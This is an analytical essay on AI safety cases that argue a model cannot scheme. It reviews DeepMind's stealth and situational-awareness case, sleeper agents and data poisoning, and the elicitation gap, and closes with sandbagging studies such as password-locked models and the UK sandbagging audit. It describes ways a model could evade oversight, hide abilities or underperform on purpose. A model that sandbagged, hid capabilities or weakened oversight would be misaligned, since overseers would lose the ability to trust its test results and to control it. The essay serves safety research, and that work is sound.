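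A model that causes severe harm by scheming has schemed, so any capability necessary for scheming is also necessary for causing severe harm by scheming. A capability necessary only for scheming successfully may not be. This difference is easy to miss in the following argument: a model cannot scheme unless it can conceal its actions for months; this model cannot do that; so this model cannot scheme, and we needn't worry about harm from scheming. The first premise is plausible only if "scheme" means "scheme for months without getting caught", but the conclusion must also cover a model that is caught after a day.

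This is equivocation, using one term with two meanings in the same argument. Barrett and colleagues warn that it can make an argument invalid even if every step appears to follow a basic rule of logic. The easiest check is to replace each use of the word "scheme" with a full description of the event and see whether anyone would still accept both premises.

The most ambitious version of the claim doesn't mention scheming. *Lessons from External Review* notes that the top-level claim in Google DeepMind's case was that the model could not cause severe harm "even if it was misaligned", although most of the text was about severe harm via scheming. The necessity premise for the broader claim would have to cover accidents too. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 and Knight Capital's trading losses in 2012 show that a faulty update can do enormous damage without any deception. A developer who has evidence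 only about scheming should limit the conclusion to harm "through scheming" and deal with accidents elsewhere.

### Substitutes

A necessity premise is false if something else can do the component's job. Suppose a developer argues that a model must be good at hiding its actions to sabotage the company. The job of hiding is to prevent the company from stopping the sabotage in time. *Lessons from External Review* suggests several other ways this could happen:

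- The model acts so fast that it finishes before anyone can respond.
- It produces so much work that reviewers miss the harmful parts, even though it makes no effort to disguise them.
- It is so good at programming that reviewers cannot understand what its code does.
- It persuades employees to reduce oversight, or convinces them that the harmful action is a good idea, so that it has nothing to hide.

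The reviewers thought that an internally deployed model would probably need situational awareness to deliberately weaken its developer's safety systems, but that it generally would not need stealth, because people could hardly keep up with the volume and speed of its output. This is a judgement rather than an experimental result, but the developer still has to show that the model could not weaken those systems without stealth.

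Persistence can also replace understanding. Barrett and colleagues point out that an agent could try one configuration after another until something works, without knowing why it works. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the agent has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the first failure gets the agent shut down, its chance is only 1%. So understanding is close to necessary when failures have immediate consequences, but not when they look like ordinary bugs. However, a developer who relies on the shutdown is again making a control argument.

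Luck can also make up for a missing capability. A model that could not work out how its company's network is organised might find a diagram of it in a document that somebody asked it to summarise. The software around a model can also supply what the model lacks, for example by storing information that it would otherwise forget. The reviewers describe three scenarios in which an employee's mistake makes severe harm possible: a badly isolated test environment, a coding assistant with excessive permissions, and a security tool whose patches get rushed through. In all three, they rate situational awareness and stealth as helpful but not necessary. The harm need not involve scheming, but a scheming model could exploit the same mistakes.

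A developer could try to exclude substitutes by describing the component more broadly. The premise could refer to "anything that prevents reviewers from noticing in time" instead of "the model is good at hiding its actions". The broader condition is much more plausible as a necessary one, but the developer would then have to rule out everything that fits it, including tired reviewers and careless employees, and tests of the model can't do that. This is the same problem as the threshold dilemma, except that the developer is choosing how broadly to describe the component rather than what level of capability to require.

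It might be better to look for substitutes by experiment. A red team could take a model that clearly lacks the component and try to get it to cause the harm in a simulation by any other means. If the model succeeds even once, the necessity premise is false for that setting. Failures are less informative. By a standard rule of thumb, 300 independent attempts without a success give 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%, and lowering that bound to 0.05% would take around 6,000. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of attempt the red team thought of. Barrett and colleagues suggest that an AI system might use strategies with no human analogue, which a human red team is especially likely to leave out.

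### When somebody else supplies the plan

Scheming reasoning includes coming up with the idea of scheming, but a model doesn't need to do this if it gets the idea from someone else. Balesni and colleagues discuss this possibility in connection with *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned a model to insert vulnerabilities into code under certain conditions. A malicious person or another AI system could train a model in this way to carry out a plan that it could not have invented or executed without the training.

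A coding model could be trained to behave normally until it sees the name of a particular bank, and then write code with a security flaw. It doesn't need to know that it has overseers or that they would object to the flaw, because whoever trained it thought about that and chose a trigger that was unlikely to come up in testing. The model could fail every test for scheming reasoning because it lacks the ability, and still write the flawed code. The necessity premise would then be false even though the absence premise was true.

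Balesni and colleagues do not count sleeper agents as schemers, because these models carry out someone else's plan. This exclusion protects the claim that scheming requires scheming reasoning, but it does not help the bank. They accept that a comprehensive safety case should still address such models, and they suggest three supplementary arguments, any of which could provide evidence for the necessity premise.

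One assumption behind the necessity premise is that nobody has poisoned the model's training data, because the developer has strict security against malicious employees and tampering by suppliers. This security is evidence about the developer rather than the model, so better capability tests won't strengthen it. If earlier AI models helped prepare the data, a scheming one could also have poisoned it, so the inability argument for the new model depends partly on a safety case for the old ones.

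One possible standard is that the model couldn't cause the harm even if someone trained it to. Meeting this standard would be very strong evidence, but it would make the rest of the argument mostly unnecessary. A model that can't cause the harm even after such training presumably can't cause it by scheming on its own either, so the developer could argue that the model is unable to cause the harm and skip the tests for scheming reasoning.

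The remaining argument is that control measures would catch the harmful behaviour during deployment. This should be easier to show for a sleeper agent than for a schemer, because a model without scheming reasoning cannot work out how to evade a monitor it didn't expect. But whoever trained the model may have known about the monitor and planned for it.

A developer can combine the three. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone has poisoned the model, a 50% chance that a poisoned model could do the harm, and a 10% chance that the control measures would then miss it. If each figure already takes the previous ones into account, the risk from poisoning is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05%. This is five times the entire 1 in 10,000 target in the robotics case. To meet the target through better security alone, the developer would have to lower the probability of poisoning to 0.2%, which would leave no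 room for any other risk.

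## The Google DeepMind case and its external review

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument about one of its own models, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mary Phuong and colleagues set it out in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. Where Balesni and colleagues had named one necessary component, Phuong and colleagues named two: situational awareness and stealth, the ability to act against overseers' wishes without anyone noticing. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the outside reviewers describe an argument with two branches:

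- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness.

The first branch is the necessity premise. Phuong and colleagues base its stealth requirement on a comparison with employees. They claim that people under a company's default oversight cannot cause severe harm, because such oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over the company. If AI agents work under similar oversight and resemble people in relevant ways, they would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled people to cause severe harm. Phuong and colleagues base the situational awareness requirement on what they describe as expert consensus.

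The second branch is the absence premise, and the evidence for it comes from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

### The reported scores

In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its technical report on the model, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro never succeeded on eight of the eleven situational awareness tests across 50 trials and had low success rates on three of the five stealth tests. Google described the model's performance as poor on situational awareness and moderate on stealth. It concluded that the model had not reached Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, a threshold in its safety framework. A model at that level has enough of both abilities that, without extra precautions, Google could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

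A model that scores zero on a test may still be able to pass it occasionally. If Google ran each test 50 times, a model with a true success rate of 5% on a test would have about an 8% chance of failing all 50 runs (0.95⁵⁰).

The stealth score is harder to interpret because Google used two different thresholds. The one in the technical report concerns the ability to get round basic oversight, while the one in the safety case concerns stealth at the level of the best humans. A moderate score is reasonable evidence that a model falls short of the best humans, but much weaker evidence that it could not get round basic oversight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes the related criticism that Google's safety framework does not specify what would count as ability or inability.

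### Needing both and lacking one

If severe harm requires both abilities, the developer only has to show that the model lacks at least one of them. Suppose that, for each ability, there is a 10% chance that the model has it and the tests missed it. The chance that the model has both is 1% if the errors are independent, but 10% if the two sets of tests are always wrong together.

Suppose there is a 2% chance of a flaw that hides both abilities, and the remaining doubt about each ability is independent. The chance that the model has both is then about 2.7% (0.02 + 0.98 × (0.08 ÷ 0.98)²), nearly three times what it would be if all the errors were independent.

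The two sets of tests might share flaws. Both rely on inferring an ability from the model's behavior in artificial tasks, and Barrett and colleagues, who later reworked the case, list this shared method as a high-severity defeater. Some tests in each set also require general competence at long tasks, so a model that loses track of what it is doing could fail them regardless of how stealthy or aware it is.

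A model might also realise that it is in a test. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models sometimes did so, and that this typically made them behave more safely but occasionally led them to misbehave. Those tests measured propensity, so they do not show that Gemini hid any ability from Phuong and colleagues. But a model that did hide its abilities would have a reason to do so in both sets of tests, and it would need some situational awareness to know when to hide them. Both sets of tests would therefore tend to be wrong about the same models, which are the ones the argument is meant to rule out.

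A developer who argues that a model lacks at least one of stealth and situational awareness, without being able to say which, must also show that both are necessary. If the model lacks only stealth, showing that situational awareness is necessary doesn't rule out severe harm, because the model already has it. The reviewers object that a stealthy model without situational awareness could still do severe harm if someone put the relevant facts in its prompt, and that persuasion could make up for a lack of stealth.

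The external review recommends arguing that the model lacks both components, so that the argument holds even if only one of them is necessary for harm. If there is a 10% chance that the model has each component, the claim that it lacks both has a 19% chance of being false if the errors are independent (1 − 0.9²) and a 10% chance if they always coincide. The recommendation therefore suits a developer who has better evidence about the model than about what harm requires. Google would have found it hard to follow because Gemini had a moderate score on stealth.

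### How the reviewers worked

The six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had backgrounds in safety engineering, machine learning, AI evaluation and governance, and some had not worked on safety cases before. Each read the case alone before discussing it, to avoid groupthink. They then reviewed it using Assurance 2.0, a method co-created by Robin Bloomfield, who also co-wrote the paper. Two of them checked the logic of every step. The team also mapped routes by which a model inside Google could cause severe harm, and wrote three counter-cases, which are arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion.

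The reviewers adopted the mindset of trying to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter its developers' confirmation bias. This is a good way to find defeaters but a less reliable way to judge how much each one matters. The reviewers' only contact with Google DeepMind was to clarify the top-level claim before they started and to invite comments on a draft near the end. They could not tell whether the company had done further unpublished risk analysis.

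They also had to define "severe harm", because Phuong and colleagues had not. They settled on a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

### The support for the necessity premise

Phuong and colleagues cite two works for the claim that severe harm requires situational awareness. The first, a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra, describes a model that deceives its overseers by reasoning about how they train and deploy it. The reviewers accept that this report supports the claim that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness, but they find nothing in it about how much a model needs or how to measure it. The second, by Ngo and colleagues, explains how situational awareness could enable deception. It also discusses failures that don't require situational awareness, such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score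 in a way its developers did not intend.

Phuong and colleagues cite three further works on the level of situational awareness required. Two mainly show that researchers can measure situational awareness and that it appears to increase with model size. The third is more relevant because it connects a model's knowledge of itself to its actions, but the reviewers think it only partly supports a threshold. The reviewers conclude that the literature shows that situational awareness is relevant to safety and varies by degree, but not that "basic" is the right minimum.

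This seems a fair reading, though it weakens a claim about scheming less than it weakens a claim about harm in general. A model can hardly hide something from its overseers on purpose without some idea that they exist. But that idea may be far simpler than anything the eleven tests measure, so a model could fail all of them and still know enough to scheme.

The requirement for stealth has weaker support. The diagram of the safety case labels the evidence that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm as "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers looked for both and found a short paragraph about the history of employee oversight, which they describe as an intuitive analogy. The analogy works only if ordinary oversight has prevented severe harm by insiders, companies watch AI agents at least as closely as they watch their staff, and the agents are similar to people in the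 ways that affect oversight. The reviewers found that none of these conditions had been established.

### Do accidents refute the claim?

To challenge the analogy, the reviewers looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm. They give two main examples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, the harm came from a single change that passed through a privileged channel after ordinary controls had failed.

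Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, so strictly speaking it is not a counterexample. CrowdStrike's outage meets the threshold. It refutes the claim that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, because that claim is not limited to intentional harm.

As worded, the top-level claim also covers accidents. The reviewers understood this to be intentional, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not a model was scheming. If so, an accident that got past oversight would be a direct objection to the claim.

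The CrowdStrike case is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that a scheming model needs top human-level stealth. Nobody at CrowdStrike was scheming, so nobody had to hide a plan or choose a change that would do great damage while looking harmless. Companies also make so many changes that a few dangerous ones will get through even good controls. If reviewers catch 99% of dangerous changes and employees make 500 dangerous mistakes over the years, reviewers will miss about five. But if the company dismisses a saboteur after the first detected attempt, the saboteur has only a 1% chance of success.

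But an accident shows what a saboteur's change could look like. A reviewer who reads only the code may be unable to tell a deliberate error from an honest one, and an agent that plants a single error does not need to keep up a deception for months. The accidents therefore weaken the claim that a schemer must be as stealthy as the best humans, but they do not refute the claim that it needs some stealth.

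The Société Générale case, which the reviewers mention only in passing, is a better example for the narrower claim. In 2008 the French bank lost about €4.9 billion after a trader built up enormous unauthorised positions and hid them behind fictitious trades. The trader acted deliberately and covertly, and the loss was well above the threshold. The reviewers count the case as a failure of oversight rather than top human-level concealment. A defender of the DeepMind case could reply that anyone who evades a bank's controls on that scale must be among the best at concealment. That reply would be circular unless the defender had a measure of stealth that did not depend on success.

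### Inability or control?

Under the comparison with employees, how much stealth a model needs depends on how well people watch it. Barrett and colleagues therefore regard the case as a control case. The reviewers had already listed this among their doubts after a first reading.

The argument may be more accurately described as partly a control case. A true inability claim has to hold even when nobody tries to stop the model. The stealth half of the argument cannot meet this standard, because it relies on overseers to stop a model that hides badly. The situational awareness half could meet it, if a model without situational awareness would be unable to form or carry out a covert plan even with nobody watching. But the model only has to lack one of the two capabilities, so the conclusion can rest on the stealth half alone, and then the developer needs evidence about the overseers.

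The reviewers found little such evidence. Phuong and colleagues do not describe who reviews the model's work, who may approve it, how quickly someone could intervene, or how they would shut the model down. They limit the case to "internal deployment", which could mean Google DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android, Chrome and Search. Oversight that is adequate for a research team's experiments might be wholly inadequate for software that billions of people use.

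One of the stealth tests provides evidence against relying on human judgement. It measures whether a model can sway a person's decision without being noticed, and the reviewers report that current models managed this 35–56% of the time. They also describe a circularity: the argument depends on oversight, but a misaligned model could weaken that oversight if AI systems help write the monitors and logging tools for later AI systems.

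### What the tests support

To weigh the test results, the reviewers asked how much more likely each result would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They expressed the answers in words, on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, because they thought that any numbers would be too subjective. Their verdicts differ between the steps of the argument:

| Step | Stealth | Situational awareness |
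|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability | Weak | Weak |

The same test failures can support one claim better than another, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose a model that lacks a particular skill fails the tests 95% of the time, and a model that has it fails 25% of the time. Someone who is 50% confident that the skill is absent should become 79% confident after seeing a failure (0.95 ÷ 1.20). The tests cover only a small part of the broader ability that matters in deployment, so a model could have that ability and still fail 70% of the time. If a model without the ability again fails 95% of the time, the same failure raises 50% confidence that the ability is absent to only 58% (0.95 ÷ 1.65).

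The main weakness of the eleven situational awareness tests is their similarity. In nine of them, the model has to notice that it cannot complete a task without changing a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. The reviewers therefore count about three distinct tests. If Google's technical report describes the same eleven, at least six of the eight tests with no successes measured the same thing.

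The tests also omit much of Phuong and colleagues' own definition of situational awareness, which covers knowing facts about language models and their deployment, using those facts to achieve objectives, and seeking new information about the current setting. The reviewers think the tests mainly measure a narrow form of the second ability. A model might know exactly where it is running and still fail the tests because it gives up too early or does not act on what it knows.

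The stealth tests are more varied, but the reviewers considered only two of the five substantial evidence for the claim. One requires the model to conceal what it has done, and the other requires it to get past an active monitor. A third requires long-term strategy, so a model could fail it through bad planning rather than a lack of stealth. The remaining two count weakly against the claim. One of them tests whether the model can sway people's decisions, which the reviewers think measures persuasion more than stealth. The comparisons with people are also uncertain, because few people took the tests and their scores varied a lot.

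These verdicts are judgements by a small team, and the two members who weighed the evidence found the exercise more useful than its outputs. The overlap among the nine tests is easier to check, and it is enough to make "eleven tests" a misleading description of the evidence. No set of behavioural tests could remove the other obstacle. All of the tests were run in isolation from much of the software that surrounds a deployed model, and the reviewers included that software in their description of the system.

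### What the authors had already conceded

The reviewers criticize the argument but not Google DeepMind's decision to publish it, which allowed outsiders to examine the argument. They commend the company for releasing the tests, call the evaluations thoughtful, and say the case is unusually explicit about its structure and its dependence on test results. They attribute the case's shortcomings to the state of the field and not only to the company.

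The reviewers list 20 defeaters and credit Google DeepMind with already noting ten of them. On the necessity premise, Phuong and colleagues had conceded that speed or superhuman programming could take the place of stealth, that a model might have more opportunities to do harm than an employee, and that companies might oversee AI agents less closely than people, partly to save money. On the absence premise, they had warned that the tests might be too hard or too specific, that the human comparisons were noisy, and that poor elicitation or sandbagging could have lowered the scores.

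According to the reviewers, Phuong and colleagues considered these defeaters important but still expected the case to hold in the near future. They did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why it was acceptable. Listing limitations is normal and helpful in a research paper, but a safety case that supports a decision also needs to answer each one.

It is unclear which kind of document this was. Google DeepMind cites the case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and states that the model did not reach an alert threshold. The company uses such thresholds in "early warning evaluations", which are supposed to flag a model before it becomes dangerous, so the company may have treated the tests as a warning system with some margin for error. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* describes the misalignment thresholds as exploratory and illustrative, and does not give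 them explicit criteria for acceptable risk.

The reviewers judged the case by the standards of a deployment decision, which may be stricter than its authors intended. Some of their demands would also rule out any argument based on testing a model from the outside. For example, they hold that such tests alone cannot provide enough assurance for a high-criticality deployment. A developer could accept that and still want to know how this case compares with the alternatives, which the review does not address. The finding about the nine similar tests and the missing threat modelling would matter under any standard.

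### The August 2026 reworking

In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues tried to use the DeepMind case as one part of a larger safety case for the fictional robotics company, which wanted to give its developers a Gemini 2.5 coding agent. The second paper shows what happens when somebody tries to rely on the argument, but it is not an independent check on the first, because Stephen Barrett and Robin Bloomfield worked on both.

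The first difficulty was that the claim did not fit the robotics company's situation. It covered deployment inside Google, and only severe harm, which the reviewers had taken to mean losses above $1 billion. The robotics company considered a $10 million loss or a single death unacceptable. Even a perfect argument that the agent could not cause a billion-dollar disaster would not have ruled out a $10 million one.

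Barrett and colleagues then examined four assumptions that the argument depends on, to see whether each was "true enough" to be a useful simplification:

- Human stealth is a good stand-in for AI stealth.
- Oversight works as well on AI systems as on people.
- The three parts of situational awareness make up the whole of it.
- A model without stealth and situational awareness lacks the ability to cause unacceptable harm.

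None of the four assumptions passed. Three had too little evidence and became defeaters. The team had already withdrawn the fourth, about oversight, because it specified no measurable quantity, so no result could have counted against it.

The team summarised 18 defeaters for the whole safety case, and 11 concern the inability branch. These include undefined terms, narrow tests and the possibility that a situationally aware model would change its behaviour when it recognised an evaluation. The count is high partly because people had already examined that branch closely. There was not yet any evidence for the safeguards in the rest of the case, so having fewer defeaters there does not show that the safeguards work.

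Barrett and colleagues also objected that the argument started from the claim that all scheming harms require stealth and situational awareness. They were surprised that it did not first list the ways those harms could occur, which is the normal order in safety engineering. Feakins and colleagues, who work in a different group, make a similar criticism of AI safety cases in general. They argue that a safety case should come from a process that identifies hazards, assesses them and sets an acceptable level of risk.

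Barrett and colleagues kept the inability branch in the published draft as a way of building confidence, but wrote that there is "a strong case for removing" it and that a future version will omit it. They noticed that their document was partly incoherent, since they relied on the DeepMind argument in one place and called it flawed in another. They would still welcome an inability case that assumed nothing about oversight, though they doubt this will remain possible for the most capable models.

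Keeping a weak argument as a supplement can lower the standard that the other arguments have to meet. The robotics company wanted to keep the probability of unacceptable harm through scheming below 1 in 40,000 over three months. If it accepted the inability branch as showing a 90% chance that the agent could not scheme, the safeguards would only have to hold the risk from an agent that could scheme to 1 in 4,000. If the agent could in fact scheme, the company would be running ten times the risk it had agreed to accept.

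## The elicitation gap

Most of the evidence in the DeepMind case consists of tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed. A failed test shows that a model did not do something under particular conditions. The model may have lacked the ability, or it may not have been trying. The testers may also have worded the prompt badly, stopped after too few attempts, left out tools that the model would have when deployed, or skipped training that would have brought the ability out.

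Success is usually easier to interpret than failure. A model that writes a working program is able to write it, however bad the prompt was. A test score is therefore a lower bound on capability, and the model may be able to do much better. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score and the best performance the model could give.

An inability argument needs an upper bound on what the model can do. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can pass 50% of a set of tests, and the model passes 20%. The argument works only if the elicitation gap is smaller than 30 percentage points. The test results don't show the gap, because it depends on the best score the model could reach, which nobody has observed. Balesni and colleagues would accept an estimate based on how much better elicitation has raised scores in the past, but they note that the techniques change too quickly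 for anyone to specify how much elicitation is enough.

The gap can arise without deception by the model or the tester. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, mention earlier research in which some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. A tester who happened to write like such a user would underestimate the model's capabilities.

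### Would it succeed if it tried?

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do a task if there is some set of conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. These conditions include the prompt and the method of choosing each word of the output. The proposal adapts an old philosophical analysis of ability, in which a sleeping pianist can still play the piano in the sense that she would succeed if she tried.

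An ability only has to appear under "some set of conditions," so it is much easier to establish than an inability. One good prompt can show that a model has an ability, but showing that the model lacks it requires ruling out every prompt that anyone could write.

"Trying" is harder to define for a language model than for a pianist. Harding and Sharadin count an output as an attempt at a task if aiming at that task best explains the output, which doesn't require assuming that models have intentions. They suggest testing whether the output changes when the question changes and stays the same when only the wording changes. For example, a model told to answer 57 to everything will get 23 + 34 right, but it will also answer 57 to 24 + 34, so it wasn't trying to add.

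Evaluators who follow this account discard outputs that were not attempts and judge the model on the rest. They treat refusals as missing data rather than evidence of inability, and a safety case should do the same. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 tasks, gets 18 wrong and solves 2. It would normally score 2%, but it solved 10% of the tasks it attempted, and the evaluators have only those 20 attempts to judge it on. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about any claim that rests on a narrow range of attempts.

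The test for trying works less well on a model that underperforms skilfully. For example, when a strong chess player imitates a beginner, her moves still depend on the position, and they don't change if someone swaps the wooden pieces for plastic ones. She therefore passes both parts of the test and appears to be trying her best. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone may not show what an output is aimed at, and that researchers may need to examine the model's internal computations.

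It is also difficult to make a model try its best on a test. A tester can offer a person a prize for a high score. With a language model, the tester can change the prompt or train the model further, but neither guarantees full effort.

### When a model has a reason to fail

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. If a developer restricts models that score well on tests for dangerous capabilities, a model with goals of its own has a reason to score badly. To do so on its own initiative, it has to recognise the test, work out what would follow from a high score, and fail convincingly. These are among the abilities that tests for situational awareness, stealth and scheming reasoning are supposed to measure.

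The argument is circular because the developer can trust a low score on a capability test only if the model isn't sandbagging, and an obvious reason to think it isn't sandbagging is that it lacks the abilities being tested. If 100 models fail a test for situational awareness, and 95 lack it while 5 have it but hid it, the developer can't tell from the scores which 5 hid it.

Balesni and colleagues propose three ways to argue that a model is not sandbagging: it is unable to, monitors would notice if it did, or the developer has prevented it.

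A developer can argue that a model is unable to sandbag because it fails tests for visible scheming. A model that can't scheme even in writing presumably can't plan to fail a test of biological weapons knowledge. But Balesni and colleagues concede in a footnote that developers can't use this argument when testing for the capabilities that sandbagging requires. The argument can therefore support a claim that the model is unable to do harm, but it can't rule out sandbagging on the scheming tests themselves.

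Monitoring can help if the model has to write out its decision to fail. Balesni and colleagues think this works as long as the model can neither disguise its scheming nor do it silently. To show that a model can do neither, the developer has to test for both abilities, and a model capable of silent scheming could fail those tests on purpose without writing out its decision.

Prevention means making sandbagging fail even when a model is capable of it. This is the most promising of the three for scheming tests because it doesn't assume that the model lacks the ability being tested. Balesni and colleagues describe prevention as an open research problem.

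A model can also underperform without deciding to. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, point out that a developer might try to remove a dangerous ability through training but only hide it. A malicious developer could also train a model to fail safety tests. Neither case requires the model to reason about scheming, so evidence that a model cannot scheme would not show that its scores reflect its abilities. Monitoring its reasoning may not reveal the underperformance either, because the model has no plan to write down.

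### Training on good examples

The main proposal for preventing sandbagging is to fine-tune the model on examples of the best possible performance. It works roughly as follows:

1. Testers write a large set of tasks and split it at random into a training half and a test half.
2. They collect excellent solutions to the training tasks, from skilled people or from another model.
3. They train a copy of the model to reproduce these solutions. The training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the demonstrated answers become more likely and other answers, including deliberate mistakes, become less likely.
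4. They check that the copy now does well on the training tasks.
5. They give it the test tasks.

The random split leaves no systematic difference between the two halves, so a model that now solves the training tasks has no obvious cue to fail the others. If it does fail them, inability becomes a more plausible explanation than sandbagging.

Balesni and colleagues list three assumptions behind this reasoning. The first is that the model can't resist the training. A very capable model might resist by gradient hacking, which means behaving during training in a way that steers the changes to its own weights. In 2024, they thought this might be far beyond the systems of the time.

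Long tasks make it easier for a model to resist training. During training, the model continues from a demonstrator's earlier steps, but during the test it continues from its own. A model that recognises its own writing could notice the difference and go back to underperforming. Balesni and colleagues leave open whether advanced models could exploit this. That is a serious gap for scheming tests because many of them require an agent to act over many steps.

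The demonstrations must also be at least as good as what the model could do if it weren't sandbagging. If they come from another model that was sandbagging, the training teaches the model to imitate weak performance. Tests of stealth have a similar problem even when nobody is sandbagging. The DeepMind case set its threshold at the level of the best humans, so average volunteers would be poor demonstrators, and nobody could provide good enough examples for a model that was stealthier than any human.

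Finally, the demonstrations have to suit the particular model. In the paper's example, a model might solve hard physics problems either by deriving an exact answer or by writing a simulation. If every demonstration uses exact mathematics, training will make the model less likely to write simulations, even if it is much better at them. Training meant to reveal the model's ability would then cause its score to underestimate that ability.

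The second preventive measure that Balesni and colleagues propose is to look for unexpected dips across a series of models. If larger models generally score higher on a test, a larger model whose score falls or stops rising deserves investigation. For example, if four successive models score 10%, 18%, 27% and 36%, and the fifth scores 21%, the fifth may be sandbagging. The developer should test at regular intervals of general capability, because a model far more capable than its predecessor might acquire strong sandbagging skills all at once.

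This check works only if the measured ability grows predictably, the forecast of that growth is accurate, and the models in the series differ only in size and computing power. Developers who change the training data or method between models don't meet the last condition. Even in a perfect series, the check would mostly catch models that sandbag clumsily. If the fifth model could score 70% but deliberately scored 44%, its result would still fit the trend.

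### Models with a password

To test whether fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities, researchers need models that they know have hidden abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues built some in 2024 by training language models to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the strong performance without the password. The models' performance with the password showed how much ability there was to recover.

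On tasks that required long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. A multiple-choice exam took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Training on one group of problems usually unlocked the others, even when each group had its own password. But training on a type of problem that had never been locked was not very effective. This suggests that developers can't rely on training with harmless tasks to reveal hidden dangerous abilities.

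The quality of the examples mattered more than the quantity. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a fairly weak model, the locked models outperformed it but often remained far below what they could do with the password, however many examples they were given. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

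They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for right answers without showing it any solutions. This often worked, but only if the model sometimes gave good answers while locked. One locked model imitated a model so weak at mathematics that it produced too few correct solutions for training to make much progress. Testers would similarly have nothing to reward if a sandbagging model never succeeded during training.

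Locking a model with a password is a crude imitation of natural sandbagging. The locked models follow a simple rule, and researchers had recently trained them to be good at the task, so their abilities may have been unusually easy to recover. In a small experiment with models that had been locked from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as many examples, though still not many.

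*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the more general objection that if a locked model is easy to unlock, success in unlocking it may show only that the lock was weak. The paper trains models in several stages, including one that makes them more resistant to prompting and another that makes them more resistant to further training. These models are a harder test for elicitation methods, but researchers still have to choose what kind of resistance to build in.

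*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also uses a stronger lock, which changes the model's internal representations as well as its outputs. To unlock the model, the researchers compare its attention heads (components that pass information between parts of a text) when it is sandbagging and when it is more honest. They produce the more honest behaviour by writing the beginning of the model's answer, because a real evaluator wouldn't have the password. This partly recovers the hidden ability. If it recovered nothing, the researchers would have no honest behaviour to compare with the sandbagging.

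### The UK sandbagging audit

The password experiments tested whether researchers could unlock a model they knew was locked. The UK AI Security Institute, working with FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether evaluators could tell which models were locked. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password. A blue team then had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were.

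Both sandbaggers started as Llama 3.3 70B, and the red team trained them to imitate a much smaller Llama model. Cedar imitated it on almost everything, and its mistakes looked natural. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list that contained 11, Cedar answered 8 and the small model answered 6. Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag exercises, and its "password" was a change from four spaces to two in the layout of its tool instructions.

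The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. The percentages below are the probabilities it gave that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | True status | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
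| Cedar | Sandbags on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

To classify a model correctly, the team had to give at least a 90% probability of sandbagging for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a benign model. The team classified one of the five models correctly before training and two after, which is worse than chance. These rules probably encouraged it to exaggerate, but its mistakes weren't limited to the probabilities it gave. After the first phase, it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

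Prompting misled the blue team because seemingly irrelevant prompts sometimes improved the benign models as much as the sandbaggers. Yew was a copy of the small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing, but the team expected a larger model to do better and read Yew's ordinary mistakes as suspicious. The probes correctly pointed to Cedar, but they also reacted to harmless quirks that the red team had added, such as double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

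Training was much more effective. The blue team trained Cedar on one correct solution from each of several tests, and Cedar's scores rose sharply. The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the capture-the-flag exercises. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points. The password had raised the score by only 13 points, so the training may have taught Oak something as well as stopping it from sandbagging. Training Oak on other tests didn't reveal the sandbagging, because Oak wasn't sandbagging on those tests.

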